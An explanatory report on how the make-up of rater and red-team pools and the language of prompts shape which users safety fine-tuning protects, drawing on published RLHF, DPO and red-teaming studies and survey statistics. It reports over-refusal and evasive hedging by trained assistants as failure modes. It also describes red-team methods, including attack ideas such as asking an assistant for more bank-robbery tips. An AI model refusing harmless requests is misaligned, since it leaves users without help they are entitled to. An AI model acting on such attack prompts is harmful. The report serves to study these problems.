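# How the make-up of rater pools and the language of training data shape which users AI safety training protects

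## How do raters and red teams shape a model's safety behaviour?

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model a command of language and a good deal of knowledge, but not a dependable habit of answering questions or refusing dangerous requests. Developers add those habits in a later round of training, for which they have relied heavily on people. Raters (also called annotators or labelers) compare a model's answers and pick the better one. Red teamers try to make the model behave badly so that the developer can record the failure and train against it.

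Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later training that aims to reduce harmful answers. Far fewer people supply its examples than use the finished model, and they write in particular languages and styles. The way the training works gives some reasons to expect that the safe behaviour they teach will hold for users unlike them and messages unlike theirs, and some to expect that it won't.

### From comparisons to behaviour

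Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that much later work has built on. They used it at OpenAI to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts, the messages a model has to answer. For about 33,000 prompts, the model then produced between four and nine answers each, and a contractor ranked them. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

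The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, on these comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for answers the raters would prefer. In the last stage, the language model answered prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from drifting far from its starting point, since a reward model is only reliable for answers like those in its training data. Raters saw none of the answers at this stage, so their preferences influenced the language model through the reward model's scores.

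The scores relate to the raters' choices by a simple formula. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the reward model's score and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

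The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who made the choice. Suppose that 100 raters see the same pair of answers and 70 of them prefer B. The best-fitting scores put B ahead by log(70/30), or about 0.85 points, whether the other 30 are inattentive people scattered evenly through the pool or every member of one community in it, who saw a problem that the rest missed. Because the last stage pushes the model towards whatever scores higher, a 70–30 split among raters can become a far more lopsided split in what the model writes.

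*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) regards this as a limitation that better execution of the method cannot remove. Its formal description of RLHF has a single human, whose wishes the reward model tries to recover, and current techniques treat differences between raters as noise, so the majority wins. Comparisons also lose the strength of a preference. In one of the paper's examples, one kind of output is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Another is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it 0. The first wins most comparisons, although the second is worth more on average. The same could happen across a pool if a minority of raters recognised a serious danger and the majority mildly liked the answer that contained it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant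 with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early study at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, let raters mark how strongly they felt, but used the marks only to discard the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

A developer can also do without the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same goal as RLHF, high reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the best solution, the probability of an answer is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt, where π and π_ref are the answer's probabilities under the new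 and starting models. That quantity is the same for A and B, so it cancels in r(A) − r(B), and the pairwise formula can be computed from the two language models' probabilities.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on this version of the formula. For each pair, it raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it makes larger adjustments when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, adds that DPO generates no new answers during fine-tuning, which saves a good deal of work. DPO doesn't change the raters' role. It can use the same pairs, and its formula, like the older one, has no term for who made the choice.

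### One risky message and the people who decide its answer

A user might type "can i have a beer with my mums sleeping pills". A harmful answer would be that one beer won't hurt. A safe answer would warn that alcohol and sleeping pills together can slow breathing dangerously, and would suggest asking a pharmacist before taking medicine meant for someone else. People influence which of these answers the trained model gives by writing the prompts, judging the answers, writing the judges' instructions, and red teaming.

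If nobody has written a training example like a user's message, the model has to rely on what it learned from other examples. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the earliest prompts, and most of the rest came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Over 96% of the data was in English. The sources have since widened. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings, along with material from vendors and examples generated by other models, some of them for safety. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI also named users, human trainers and researchers as sources.

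If the message does turn up and the model offers both the harmful answer and the safe one, a rater has to choose between them. The rater is usually a stranger to the person who wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters might misread what a user intended, and the raters also could not see where an answer would end up. One rater may notice that the pills belong to somebody else and want the answer to address that, while another may see an ordinary question about a drink and mark the longer reply down as a lecture. Early in the project, the researchers asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the text contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

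Raters' decisions in doubtful cases depend partly on their instructions. At OpenAI, researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so raters could judge a risky prompt by opposite priorities at different stages. InstructGPT mostly did what users asked, even when that could cause harm, so it is a poor example of a model trained to refuse. The instructions may also have had an unintended effect. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came partly from telling raters to reward humility about what one knows, but they did not test this. A year later, Casper and colleagues could find no public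 research on how the framing of instructions affects the result.

In red teaming, the same person writes the prompts and judges the replies. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) asked crowdworkers to talk to an assistant and "make the AI behave badly". After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers gathered 38,961 attacks this way. They used comparisons from attacks on one of their models to train a preference model (also called a reward model) to give harmful replies low scores, and used its scores to build safer assistants. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined and encouraged workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for upsetting material. Workers therefore tested the dangers they thought of and used their own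 judgment to decide which reply was worse. A red teamer who never thinks about people borrowing each other's medicine, for example, won't test how the assistant responds to it.

Developers still use people for some of this work. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that crowd workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, alongside training towards a written set of principles. Models now do other parts. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing between refusals written by people and refusals the model produced under a special instruction as the preferred answers for safety training with DPO. The developers chose the model's refusals because the human ones were text the model was unlikely to produce, and training towards them raised the refusal rate and damaged other abilities. In this set-up,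 people don't write the refusals, but somebody still has to decide which requests deserve one.

### Inputs and judges

A training set for safety therefore combines a sample of inputs, the messages from which the examples start, with a sample of judges, the people who choose the better answer under whatever instructions they have. In a design like that of Ganguli and colleagues, red teamers supply both the messages and the judgments. In most other designs the two samples are drawn separately, and a developer can widen either one alone. If raters from fifty countries all read prompts in standard English, the sample of judges is broad but the sample of inputs is narrow. The inputs can also cover languages that the judges don't speak. Raters for InstructGPT sometimes used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in such languages.

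A narrow range of training prompts and a narrow rater pool cause different failures. If the prompts are too narrow, a model may fail to detect the danger in an unfamiliar message, even when every rater would agree on the right answer. A fault in InstructGPT may be a harmless example. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues thought this happened because few of their training prompts contained false premises. If the rater pool is too narrow, the model may interpret the message correctly but give an answer that satisfies those raters and that other people would find dangerous or insulting. More varied prompts won't fix this if the same people judge the answers.

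Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's scores predicted their crowdworkers' choices well, at least for answers resembling the training data. It followed that users would prefer the trained model at a predictable rate "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". The researchers could check these predictions only within their own rater pool and data, not for other people and texts.

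Some early evidence suggested that training could transfer to new raters and other languages. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who had contributed nothing to the training, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. InstructGPT could also follow an instruction in French to write a story about a time-travelling frog, although its training data contained very little French. Neither result is much evidence about safety, because both concern helpfulness. The new raters also came through the same vendors as the old ones, and the researchers picked the few examples in other languages.

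### What it means for a user to be protected

A user is protected when the model refuses or gives a safer answer wherever the developer's rules call for it, and answers fully and competently everywhere else, however the user writes. The same rules also matter to people affected by an answer they didn't ask for, such as the target of a harassing message.

A model can fall short of this in three ways. Under-protection means giving a harmful answer where the rules require a refusal or a safer reply, as when the model tells the user with the beer to go ahead. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request or hedging needlessly, as when someone asks how long before bed to take their own prescribed sleeping pill and the model declines to discuss medication. Third, the model can comply but give a poorer answer than another user would get. It might leave out the warning about driving the next morning,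 or reply in the wrong language. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages, and Anthropic notes that the output quality of its 2026 models varies by language.

In training, reducing under-protection tends to increase over-refusal, and vice versa. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both largely fixed this. Among the assistants that Ganguli and colleagues tested, the hardest to attack were those that generated sixteen replies and kept the least harmful, but these tended to be harmless by being evasive. A count of harmful answers alone would rank such a system first. Developers now often report both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor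 both in handling unsafe requests and in avoiding unnecessary refusals. Neither measure would detect a drop in the quality of answers that are neither harmful nor refusals. An average over all users can also hide that a model refuses one group too often and another too rarely.

Groups of users differ in what they ask and how they write. Apart from language itself, the differences in writing that matter most here are dialect and register. A dialect is a variety of a language used in a region or by a community. In African American English, for example, "she be working Saturdays" means she usually works on Saturdays. A register is the variety a speaker picks for an occasion. The same person may text a friend "u free sat?" and write to a client "Would you be available on Saturday?"

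The message about the pills is written like a text message. A nurse might ask the same question as "Is it safe to combine alcohol with a sedative prescribed for another person?", and the answer should carry the same warning. A model that has learned to warn the nurse may or may not warn the other user. Its pretraining data included plenty of informal writing, which gives some reason to hope that it will. But Casper and colleagues point out that a model can behave badly in deployment even if every reward during its training was correct, because the messages in deployment can always differ from those in training. The raters' choices cannot show whether the model will give the warning in both cases, since they cover only the messages that the raters saw.

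## Who have the raters and red teamers been, and what do developers disclose?

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published surveys of the people who had rated and attacked their models. The surveys are small, and both companies have since replaced those models, so the figures are out of date. The researchers also explained how they picked their workers, and those methods affected the pools at least as much as nationality or age did. Later disclosures cover larger groups in less detail.

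### OpenAI's contractors

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. They kept the team small to stay in close contact with contractors who did the task full-time. Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. These percentages fit four, four and three people out of 18, with one person each from seven other countries, including Albania, Colombia and Zimbabwe. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and 17 had at least an undergraduate degree. The roughly half of the team who did not answer may have differed from those who did.

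Ten of the 18 respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, but the published categories include no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshi and Indian respondents probably chose the nearest label. The researchers wrote that their raters mostly came from the United States or Southeast Asia, which seems to repeat the confusion between South and Southeast Asia, since only seven of the 18 were American or Filipino.

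Everyone who produced training data had first passed a four-part screening test. In the first part, candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content. In the second, they ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers had done both tasks themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. In the third part, candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. In the fourth, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for 75% agreement on the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third, but these were soft cutoffs, and they used their own judgment to make the final choice.

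The researchers asked the last question because they wanted a team that could recognise sensitive speech about many different groups, but for legal reasons they could not hire people by demographic criteria. Asking about knowledge instead was a sensible workaround, though a candidate's confidence is weak evidence of that knowledge. Someone may feel comfortable judging speech about a community without knowing its slang.

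Two of the four parts of the screening test rewarded agreement with OpenAI's researchers, so a pool from ten countries could still lean towards the views of one company's staff. A candidate who found a remark insulting when the researchers did not would have lost credit, even if the candidate understood it better. It's hard to tell how strong this effect was. The separate group of raters who had contributed nothing to the training did not take the test, and they agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. Screening evidently did not produce an unusually like-minded team, but it may still have selected raters whose views were closer to the researchers', which agreement among raters does not measure.

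OpenAI had picked raters in a similar way for a 2020 project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. It kept people who passed a threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers, and dismissed the weakest performers as the work went on. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. The American share was much lower in the InstructGPT survey two years later, but the drop amounts to about six people, and a few hires can greatly change the national make-up of such small pools.

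Customers supplied 26,584 of the prompts that OpenAI used to train the reward model, and contractors wrote the other 6,623. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this biased the group towards people in the company's networks. A limit of about 200 prompts per organisation kept any one customer from dominating the data. Contractors marked about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, so most of what the raters judged had little to do with safety.

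The 96% figure for English came from a language classifier that sorted about 110,000 items. The researchers thought the true share might be 99% or higher because the classifier made mistakes. At 99%, all other languages combined would account for only about 1,100 items. The paper lists 36 of these languages, from Spanish to Tibetan, but not Filipino or Bengali, although people from the Philippines and Bangladesh made up nearly half of the raters who gave a nationality. Hiring raters from those countries evidently added little data in their languages.

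A classifier of this kind also doesn't identify dialect or register. The real prompts probably included some non-standard writing, since the sample prompts, which the researchers made up to resemble them, include a question that misspells "indigenous" and a request to turn "It real bad for I to make do of this" into Standard American English. These few invented examples don't show how common such writing was, and in the second one the user wants the non-standard English corrected.

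### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic began by inviting workers in the United States who held the "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They also tried MTurk's general and international workers, but thought these workers' data was considerably lower in quality. They had only spot-checked the data, not studied it systematically, but on that basis they excluded most of the world's crowdworkers from the MTurk part of the pool.

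Roughly 20 workers soon accounted for about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept the people whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They vetted Upwork freelancers in a similar way. This gave them about 30 "select" workers, half from MTurk and half from Upwork, who regularly received the high-priority tasks. The MTurk workers were faster and usually produced 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons, so about 15 people made most of its judgments.

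Twenty-eight select workers answered a survey. Nineteen were White, three Asian, one Black and one Hispanic, and four chose "other". Nobody was 55 or older, and 20 had a college or graduate degree.

OpenAI chose raters for their agreement with its researchers, whereas Anthropic chose people who wrote well and held interesting conversations. Bai and colleagues guessed that such people would also be good judges of answers. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, when two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Choosing raters this way made them less likely to echo the company, but the same workers also wrote the messages, so the preference for good writers affected the inputs as well as the judgments. Someone who types like the user with the beer and the sleeping pills might do badly on a check for sophisticated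 dialogue. A skilled writer can imitate that user's style, but has to think of doing so.

The researchers also influenced the messages more directly by sending the select workers ideas for tricking the assistant. One was to thank it for yesterday's tips on getting away with a bank robbery and ask for a few more. Another was to ask why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. These suggestions probably made the attacks more inventive, but they came from the same few people who had designed the project.

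A second, larger group of MTurk workers in the United States may have mattered more for safety. They mainly did red teaming and worked on a less regular schedule. Red teaming supplied about 44,000 of the project's roughly 162,000 comparisons, almost all of them collected when only the earliest model was available.

Ganguli and colleagues counted 324 people in Anthropic's red team, all in the United States. MTurk supplied 307 of them, mainly for piecework, and Upwork supplied the other 17. Of the 115 who answered a survey, 94 were White (82%), ten Black, three Asian and one Hispanic. None was aged 18 to 24, and 64% had a college or graduate degree. Bai and colleagues reported the same figures for 115 "general workers", so the two papers almost certainly describe the same survey.

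Ganguli and colleagues thought that White people were only slightly over-represented among their workers, because the census put the White share of the US population at 75.8%. This comparison understates the over-representation. The census records Hispanic origin separately from race, so its figure includes many Hispanic people, whereas each worker in the survey appears in a single category. Nearly one in five US residents is Hispanic, so a group of 115 with the same make-up as the country would have had about 20 Hispanic members, but this group had one. The researchers did point out that their workers were about twice as likely as the population to have a degree.

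Even an accurate demographic profile of the workers would not show who produced most of the attacks. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of more than 600 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. The survey counts each respondent equally, regardless of how many attacks they produced. It was also anonymous, so the researchers could not examine whether people from different groups attacked the model in different ways or with different success. It is also impossible to tell how many of the 50 most active workers took part. If most of them were over 45, for example, the table of ages would not show it.

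There is a good case for keeping the survey anonymous, since it asked about sexual orientation and disability, and few people would want a client to keep those answers with a record of their work. But anonymity also means that even the most detailed tables from 2022 describe only the workforce as a whole, and don't show what each worker contributed to the model's training.

### Experts from many countries

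OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4 in August 2022. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company acknowledged that its selection of red teamers "introduces some biases" and that the selection had probably affected how they interpreted particular risks and how they probed the model's politics and values.

The red team for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could also listen and speak, was more international. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its more than 100 outside members spoke a total of 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They tested the model in four phases of 10, 30, 65 and 65 people, so some probably took part more than once. They reported expertise in 26 fields, including chemistry, child safety and linguistics. The card's description of the team does not include age, gender or ethnicity.

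These totals also leave out how many people spoke each language and how much testing they did in it. A Swahili speaker who tested only in English would still add Swahili to the language count without producing any Swahili data. Similarly, an even spread across countries would mean three or four people from each, but the team could have had 70 members from one country and one or two from each of the others.

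Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) wrote in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that the ideal mix of red teamers depends on the system and may vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. Their examples mostly concern subject matter. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's potential to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, it was more concerned with misinformation and how the images represented people. OpenAI's staff generally decide first what to test, and the outside experts then narrow or widen the list.

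Experts can notice dangers that a crowdworker would miss. A chemist, for instance, can tell whether instructions for making a toxin would work. But expertise is a poor guide to how ordinary users write. A doctor testing a model for dangerous medical advice would probably think to ask about mixing alcohol and sedatives, but might phrase the question much as a nurse would.

These experts also have less say in what counts as harmful than Anthropic's crowdworkers had in 2022, when a worker's choice of the more harmful reply went straight into the training data. At OpenAI, red teamers record their prompts and the model's answers, often with an estimate of the risk. The company then decides whether an example breaks its policies. If no policy applies, it decides whether to write a new one or change what it wants the model to do.

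Red teamers' prompts can have more influence than their judgments. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate a larger set of prompts from those the red teamers wrote, then used that set to check that the system refused or sufficiently rewrote requests that broke the rules. For GPT-4o, red teaming findings sometimes guided the creation of synthetic data (examples written by a model). A small team's idea of a dangerous request can therefore spread through thousands of examples. If the original prompts are all in fluent standard English, the generated ones probably will be too, unless someone asks for variety.

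The main pools compare as follows. All four are historical.

| Pool | People | Published background | Main basis for selection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT raters, 2022 | About 40 | 19 answered a survey; 4 Filipino, 4 Bangladeshi, 3 American; 14 under 35 | Agreement with researchers; handling of sensitive prompts | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Anthropic "select" raters, 2022 | About 30 | 28 answered; 19 White, 1 Hispanic; none 55 or older | Quality and variety of their conversations | Bai and colleagues |
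| Anthropic red team, 2022 | 324 | 115 answered; 94 White, 1 Hispanic; none aged 18–24 | US crowdworkers, mostly from MTurk | Ganguli and colleagues |
| GPT-4o red team, 2024 | More than 100 | 45 languages; 29 countries; 26 fields | Expertise, with some attention to background | OpenAI |

### What developers disclose now

Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to the company's Risk Report of August 2026, as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). That is about 150 times the size of the company's 2022 red team.

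The figure counts everyone who had access, even if they did little. In 2022, about 15% of the red team produced 80% of its attacks. If the work on the newer platforms were equally concentrated, about 7,700 people would do 80% of it. The real share could be quite different, but the example shows why a headcount is a poor measure of how many people shape a model. It also doesn't show where those people live or what languages they speak.

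Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has tried to get developers to publish more through its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about their models. One question covers the methods a developer uses to acquire the data for building a model. CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the company a 1 for its answer, citing the system card for Claude 4. The data sources listed there include "data-labeling services and paid contractors", the public web, other companies, users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself.

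The question is about methods, so naming the kinds of source is a fair answer. But the same answer would fit 30 contractors in California or 50,000 around the world, so a good score on this question doesn't show that outsiders can find out who the contractors were. The passage on crowd workers in Anthropic's September 2026 system card is similar, since it describes them by their tasks.

Ahmad and colleagues listed details about red teaming that a developer might choose to disclose, including which versions of a model people tested and when, which categories of risk they covered, the testers' backgrounds and areas of focus, and examples that affected decisions. The list is a good start, but every item is optional and the developer decides how much detail to give. "Backgrounds" could mean a list of professions, as it largely did for GPT-4o, or a breakdown by language and age.

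To work out which users a pool might leave out, an outsider would need figures on judgments and prompts as well as on raters. The most useful would be the share of safety comparisons made by raters from each country and age group, and the share of prompts in each language and, where possible, each dialect and register. Publishing both would also show when a company has broadened its rater pool but not its prompts, or the reverse. InstructGPT, for example, had Bangladeshi raters but no Bengali prompts.

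Developers have some reasons not to disclose who their raters and red teamers are. Detailed tables could expose individuals in a small pool. Anthropic's select group, for example, had one Black member among the 28 who answered, and colleagues who shared a chat channel with that person might have recognised the entry. This privacy argument is much weaker for a workforce of 50,000, because totals by country or language would identify hardly anyone if the company merged the smallest groups. Another reason is commercial secrecy. In 2022 Anthropic told its red teamers that the project was confidential and that they should not share any details. Dialect is also harder to report than age or nationality, which workers can give in a short survey, because somebody would have to read or classify the messages to learn how they were written.

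## When can a rater pool stand for the users it leaves out?

Survey researchers have spent decades working out when the answers of a few people can stand for those of many. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that AI developers could use this knowledge because a rating task resembles a web survey. In both, people choose from a set of possible answers to a question, and the results depend on who agrees to take part. A survey team starts by naming its target population, the people it wants to draw conclusions about. AI researchers haven't settled who that population is for their work. In a footnote, Eckman and her co-authors left open whether it is the people who use a model or the people it affects. Eckman (2025) still listed "What population do we weight to?" as a question for further research in a conference talk.

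### What the raters' judgments are for

The choice of rater population depends on why a developer consults raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three possible reasons, called extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters apply the developer's judgment to more cases than its staff have time to decide. The developer should hire people who decide as its staff would, and it can overrule them when they don't. These raters don't need to resemble the users. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and, by proxy, to OpenAI's.

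When a developer uses raters as evidence, they tell it something it doesn't know. For a factual question, such as whether it is dangerous to drink a beer with sleeping pills, a few pharmacists are more useful than a cross-section of the public. People can also foresee harms to themselves that outsiders miss, so for such questions Coyne recommends raters from a wide range of groups, though not necessarily in proportion to each group's size. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the pool should normally represent that community.

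Under the authority model, raters settle a question because they represent the public, as a small legislature would. Coyne thinks the raters must be chosen at random or in some other representative way, and the developer must agree to be bound by their decisions. Paying people to compare answers doesn't give them this authority, and none of the pools from 2022 had it.

A single message can call for several kinds of judgment. Whether alcohol and sedatives are a dangerous mixture is a matter of fact. Whether a warning about them sounds condescending depends on how users hear it. Whether the assistant should discuss another person's prescription is a matter of policy, which the developer could decide itself or put to the public. Coyne recommends collecting judgments on each question separately, from raters chosen to suit it. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how to combine the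 results into one reward.

The purpose of the judgments affects who should rate much more than it affects which messages the developer needs. A company that only wants raters to apply its own policy can reasonably hire people who think like its staff. But it presumably also wants the model to follow that policy when a teenager writes in slang, so the messages still have to reflect how its users write.

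### Coverage bias

A survey team draws its sample from a sampling frame, such as a population register or a list of telephone numbers. Coverage error arises when the frame omits part of the target population. According to *TED-On* (2019), a framework for research with data from online platforms, this error exists before anyone draws a sample. For the red team at Anthropic, the frame was in effect US workers on two platforms. A user in Manila could not join, however carefully the researchers chose among the workers they could reach. The attacks were also incomplete, since Ganguli and colleagues found none that tried to get the models to write harmful programs, even though the models had learned partly from Python code.

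Simple algebra gives the size of the resulting bias. Let W be the share of the target population that the frame leaves out, C the average among the people it covers, and L the average among those it leaves out. The true average is (1 − W)C + WL. A study that reaches only the covered people measures C, so it is wrong by

C − [(1 − W)C + WL] = W(C − L).

Ferreira and Goyeneche (2026), in *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample*, use this formula for people a census missed, and it works equally well for testers. Suppose a team of testers leaves out 25% of a model's users, and each tester writes as similar users normally would. The model gives a safe answer to 98% of risky messages from the users the team represents and to 80% from those it leaves out. The testers will measure 98%. If both groups send risky messages equally often, the true rate across all users is 0.75 × 98% + 0.25 ×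 80% = 93.5%, so the bias is 4.5 percentage points.

The error looks worse when counted in unsafe answers. The testers would expect 2 per 100 risky messages, but there would be 6.5, and 5 of those would go to the quarter of users the team left out.

The formula also applies to judgments. Suppose the rater pool covers 75% of users, and 10% of those users and 50% of the others would find an answer insulting. Raters from the covered group would estimate that 10% of all users would be insulted, when the true share is 20%.

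But the overall bias is a poor guide to how well the model protects a very small group. If the testers left out only 1% of users, the same 18-point gap would shift the average by less than 0.2 points, yet those users would still get an unsafe answer to one risky message in five.

The bias would vanish if the people left out were much like everyone else, since C and L would then be equal. But the two groups can differ a lot, even when a government tries to reach everybody. Uruguay's 2023 census missed an estimated 10.3% of the population. In Montevideo, it missed about 18% of people in the poorest areas and about 3% in the richest. It also missed 14–15% of adults aged 25 to 35. The people it counted were therefore older and better off than the country as a whole.

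Uruguay's statistics institute tried to make up for some of the households it had missed by copying the records of similar households it had counted. Its estimates barely changed, because the copied households resembled the counted population and not the missing one. Similarly, prompts that a model generates from red teamers' examples may resemble those examples and not what the users left out of the pool would write.

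People in many groups have some chance of joining a rater pool, but a low one. Ferreira and Goyeneche give a version of the formula for this case, in which the bias is roughly the covariance between a person's chance of taking part and the quantity measured, divided by the average chance of taking part. Suppose half of a model's users get safe answers 98% of the time and the other half 80%, so the true average is 89%. If people in the better-protected half are twice as likely to join the pool, they will make up two-thirds of it. The average measured in the pool will then be 92%, which is 3 points too high.

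### Why more raters don't remove the bias

*balance* (2023), which describes software for weighting surveys, distinguishes coverage error from sampling error, which comes from chance in who enters the sample. Only sampling error reliably shrinks as the sample grows. In the example with 98% and 80%, the result from 100 test messages would usually fall within about 3 points of 98%, and the result from 10,000 would usually fall within 0.3 points. The true figure would still be 93.5%, so the larger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

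Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox. Meng shows that the error of a sample average is always the product of three quantities:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity measured, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and that quantity. A larger ρ, positive or negative, means the sample favours people with high or low values more strongly. Data on the 2016 US presidential election suggested that ρ was only about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With 2.3 million responses, or 1% of eligible voters, the square root is about 10 and σ is about 0.5, so the error is roughly 2.5 percentage points, which is typical of a random sample of 400 people.

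Surveys of vaccination in India had a much larger bias. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys from 2021 with the official count of adults who had received a first dose. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was off by 37 percentage points on average, while the smaller, with a median of 2,700, was off by 14.

A developer that expands its pool from 300 people to 50,000 through the same recruitment channels should therefore expect steadier estimates but much the same bias. The expansion helps more if it brings in people who previously had no chance of joining.

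### What weighting could do for the 2022 red team

A pool can also be effectively smaller than its headcount if a few people do most of the work. One way to calculate its effective size is to square each person's share of the work, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total. Ten people with equal shares count as ten. If one of them does 91% of the work and the others do 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Political scientists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament.

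In Anthropic's red team, about 50 of the 324 members produced roughly 80% of the attacks. If those 50 had contributed equally, and the other 274 had divided the remaining 20% equally, the squares would add up to

50 × 0.016² + 274 × (0.2/274)² ≈ 0.013,

which gives about 77 effective contributors. Any inequality within either group would lower the number, so 77 is close to the maximum.

By this number, a person's thousandth attack adds no new perspective. That understates what an inventive worker contributes, but it fits some of the data well. Ganguli and colleagues found workers who reused a template, asking for an insulting term that began with a certain letter for a certain group, then changing the letter and the group. They also repeated their comparison of models while allowing for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill, and the main results held. This is good evidence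 that a few workers hadn't distorted the ranking of the models, but it doesn't rule out dangers that none of the busiest workers thought of.

When a sample contains too few members of a group, survey researchers usually give each member more weight. A person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this idea on labels for offensive language. They assumed a population split evenly between strict people, who were more likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and lenient people. Starting from real labels for 3,000 tweets, they simulated a balanced pool and pools in which lenient raters outnumbered strict ones by two or three to one. They then trained a classifier on the labels from each pool.

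In the two-to-one pool, lenient raters needed a weight of 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 and strict raters a weight of 0.5/0.333 = 1.5. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the researchers used each lenient label once and each strict label twice. Without this correction, the classifiers' probabilities diverged from the share of people who would call a tweet offensive, and the gap widened as the two types of rater grew more different. With the correction, the probabilities were about as good as those from the balanced pool.

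Accuracy in yes-or-no judgments of whether a tweet was offensive hardly differed between the pools, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the problem. For hate speech, the correction did not help across the full set of tweets, where positive labels were rare, but it did help on ambiguous tweets.

The simulation favoured weighting because all strict raters had the same tendency, so three of them could stand in for six. Real groups are more varied. Weights also help only if they are based on characteristics related to the judgments, and the developer needs accurate information on those characteristics for both the raters and the population. Eckman and colleagues warned in 2024 that some crowdworkers give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy.

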